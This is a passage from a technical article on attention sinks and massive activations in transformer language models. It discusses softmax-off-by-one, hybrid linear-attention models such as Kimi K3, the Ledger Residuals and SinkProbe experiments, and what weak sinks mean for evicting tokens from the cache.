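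It also shares a weakness with real sinks. The sum grows with the number of tokens, so the gate opens as the text gets longer. Suppose every token has a score of zero and $b_h$ is 9.1. With 1,000 tokens, the extra term takes 90% of the attention. With 131,072 tokens, it takes about 6%, and the head adds an average of irrelevant value vectors at more than nine times the strength it had with 1,000 tokens. The factor in the Qwen experiments doesn't contain such a sum. In GPT-OSS, the problem affects only the full-attention layers.

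The extra term doesn't necessarily replace the sink at the first token. Yang and Song found a first-token sink in the full-attention layers of GPT-OSS, and the small softmax-off-by-one model that Xiao and colleagues trained performed better when its first tokens were kept in the cache. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) cites an earlier result that softmax-off-by-one removes the sink but leaves the massive activations in place. The results differ on whether the sink remains, perhaps because a fixed score of zero is hard for a head to use and models learn to use it more in some training runs than in others.

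### Hybrids with linear attention

The fixed-size memory of a linear-attention layer is a table $S_t$. For each token, the model partly erases the table and adds a product of the new key and value:

$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t S_t W_O$$

$F_t$ controls how much of the old content stays. These layers have no attention weights that must sum to one, so they don't need a sink. In hybrid models, massive activations peak just before the remaining full-attention layers.

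Su, Sun and colleagues measured how regular this pattern is for five kinds of linear attention, in models with one full-attention layer in every twelve. In at least 99.4% of cases, the sink token's largest value within a stretch of linear layers came directly before the next full-attention layer. When they trained small models with a single full-attention layer in an early, middle or late position, the peak moved with that layer. In one of these models, the peak was visible after only a billion training tokens.

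A trace of one 1.3-billion-parameter model explains the shape of the peaks. Layer 11 writes a huge value into one coordinate of the sink token. Layer 12, which uses full attention, directs much of its attention to that token, then adds a value of the opposite sign that cancels most of the first. In a standard transformer, this cancellation doesn't happen until the last few layers.

Adding output gates to the few full-attention (softmax) layers greatly shrinks the peaks, while removing the default gates from the many linear layers makes the peaks only moderately larger. This is further evidence that massive activations in hybrid models serve the softmax layers.

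Hybrid models, which combine linear and full attention, also need massive activations. Su, Sun and colleagues took six models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters and set the first token's four largest coordinates to zero before each full-attention layer. In a second experiment, they instead kept the huge values in place through the linear-attention layers between the points where those values peak.

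| Test | Normal | Peaks deleted | Peaks connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 70.13% | 66.78% | 70.10% |
| Finding a planted fact, first version | 71.00% | 19.33% | 71.13% |
| Finding a planted fact, third version | 36.93% | 4.27% | 37.13% |
| Answering from a passage (SQuAD) | 37.78% | 32.02% | 42.19% |
| Mean of four retrieval tasks on real text | 35.28% | 19.38% | 37.08% |
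| Perplexity on WikiText | 11.63 | 20.10 | 11.62 |

Deleting the peaks hurts retrieval far more than everyday reasoning. In two of the models, deleting four random coordinates had almost no effect. LLaMA2's collapse after zeroing might have happened because normalization enlarged the first token's other coordinates. That can't be the whole cause of the losses in these hybrids, because substantial losses remained when the researchers held the normalization factor at its original value.

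Connecting the peaks, which spreads massive activations over more layers, slightly improved retrieval. If massive activations interfered with a model's use of its context, this should have made retrieval worse. The method isn't yet practical, because it first needs a normal run of the model to find which values to hold in place, and the gain on planted facts was less than one point.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, applies several of these ideas at a much larger scale. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens. Its model card lists 69 linear-attention layers and 24 gated-attention layers. SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, describes the gated layers as softmax attention with an output gate. These 24 layers are the only ones whose cache grows with the text.

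K3 also uses a method called Attention Residuals, which replaces the plain running sum of layer outputs with a learned weighting of what earlier groups of layers produced. Later layers can give a huge value from an early layer little weight instead of having to subtract it, so a long plateau is no longer automatic. K3 has no position encoding either, as Rizwan and colleagues point out, so extending its context window doesn't require a step like YaRN. It therefore couldn't fail in the same way the standard model did in the RULER comparison.

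Kimi (2026) says in its launch post that the gates make attention more selective, but gives no sink measurements. It reports that K3 scored 90.4 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, using the full million-token window without shortening earlier text. This is evidence that the whole design works with long inputs, but it doesn't show what the gates contributed or whether K3 has sinks. The smaller Kimi Linear, which uses the same kind of linear attention, does have massive activations.

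### Two results that point the other way

Vemula tested whether massive activations arise because a transformer uses one running sum for two purposes, as working memory and as the source of the final prediction. The modified architecture, Ledger Residuals, separates them. Each block reads and writes a scratch stream $D$, from which it can also erase. A second stream $C$ only accumulates:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\, P(D_\ell)$$

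The factor $c_\ell$ sets how much of the scratch stream to copy, and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the model predicts the next token from $C$ alone. If the double role caused massive activations, $C$ should be free of them.

The table shows the models with 290 million parameters, which all had similar perplexities. The size ratio compares the most prominent coordinate with the median one, using averages over all tokens. The last column gives that coordinate's size at the first token divided by its average size.

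| Model and stream | Size ratio | First token relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Ledger, protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Ledger, protected stream, stronger penalty on copying | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Ledger, scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |

Coordinate 22 dominates both Ledger streams and is largest at the first token. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the massive activation wherever it reads its answer, and that massive activations are therefore probably functional.

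This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. $P$ starts as the identity map, so the protected stream begins training as a weighted sum of copies of the scratch stream. A large coordinate in $D$ will appear in $C$ unless the model learns to filter it out. The scratch stream still feeds ordinary softmax attention, so any need for a sink remains. The experiment is evidence against the idea that the double role causes large values, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model needs them once its heads have gates.

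It isn't clear that these models have massive activations. In the standard one, the prominent coordinate is no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough size for the coordinate at the first token. In the protected stream, this is about 24 times the median coordinate's average, while the usual criterion is about 1,000 times. The models are also small, and Vemula trained only one of each kind. Those with 290 million parameters have a higher perplexity than those with 160 million, about 56 against 41, which suggests that the larger models were far from fully trained.

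The other negative result comes from SinkProbe, a set of measurements that Rizwan and colleagues applied to four small models. The first used standard softmax attention, the second added gates, the third was a K3-style hybrid, and the fourth added Attention Residuals. Gating did not have its published effect in this test.

Each of the four models has about one million parameters, roughly 15,000 times fewer than the largest model in the Qwen experiments. Sink shares varied about fivefold between runs of the same design, which could hide even a large effect of the gate. Two teams have independently found the effect in models with 7 and 15 billion parameters. The SinkProbe result therefore suggests that gating may not work in very small models, or that its effect is hard to detect there. Rizwan and colleagues warn against using their models to predict results at large scale.

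They also found that changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink, so architecture alone doesn't determine a model's sinks. The sink share, the largest values and the model's preference for facts in certain positions varied independently of one another. If this independence holds in large models, removing the sink won't by itself make a model use the middle of a long text as reliably as its ends.

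### Evicting tokens when the sink is weak

A model with a weak sink should perform almost as well after its first token leaves the cache. If the sink's value vector is near zero, evicting it nearly doubles the length of a head's output when the sink receives the standard Qwen model's average share of attention, but adds only about 5% at the gated model's average share. Plain window attention might then be enough, with no need to keep the first four tokens in the cache as StreamingLLM does.

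Evicting ordinary tokens could do slightly more damage in a model without a strong sink. Softmax redistributes the evicted tokens' attention among all the tokens that remain, and a strong sink absorbs much of it. If an eviction method deletes tokens that hold a tenth of the attention outside the sink, the weights of the remaining ordinary tokens grow by about 6% when the sink's share is 46.7%, and by about 11% when it is 4.8%. The gate scales the correct output and the error equally, so it doesn't change these proportions.

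Eviction methods that rank tokens by attention automatically keep a strong sink. In a gated model, they may rank the first token low and evict it early, which should do little harm by the same arithmetic. But a few heads could still rely on that token even if the average sink share is low, so it would be worth checking each head's sink share before removing the protection.

### Sinks at a million tokens

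As of September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues knew of no sink measurements in a deployed model at one million tokens. They have published a plan to take such measurements using K3's released weights. They fixed the text lengths, sample sizes and pass marks in advance so that they can't change these to fit the results.

In K3, only the 24 softmax layers have attention weights in which attention to the first token can be measured. In the other 69 layers, a study would have to look for massive activations in the hidden states instead. The hybrids that Su, Sun and colleagues examined suggest looking first at the linear layer directly before each softmax layer.
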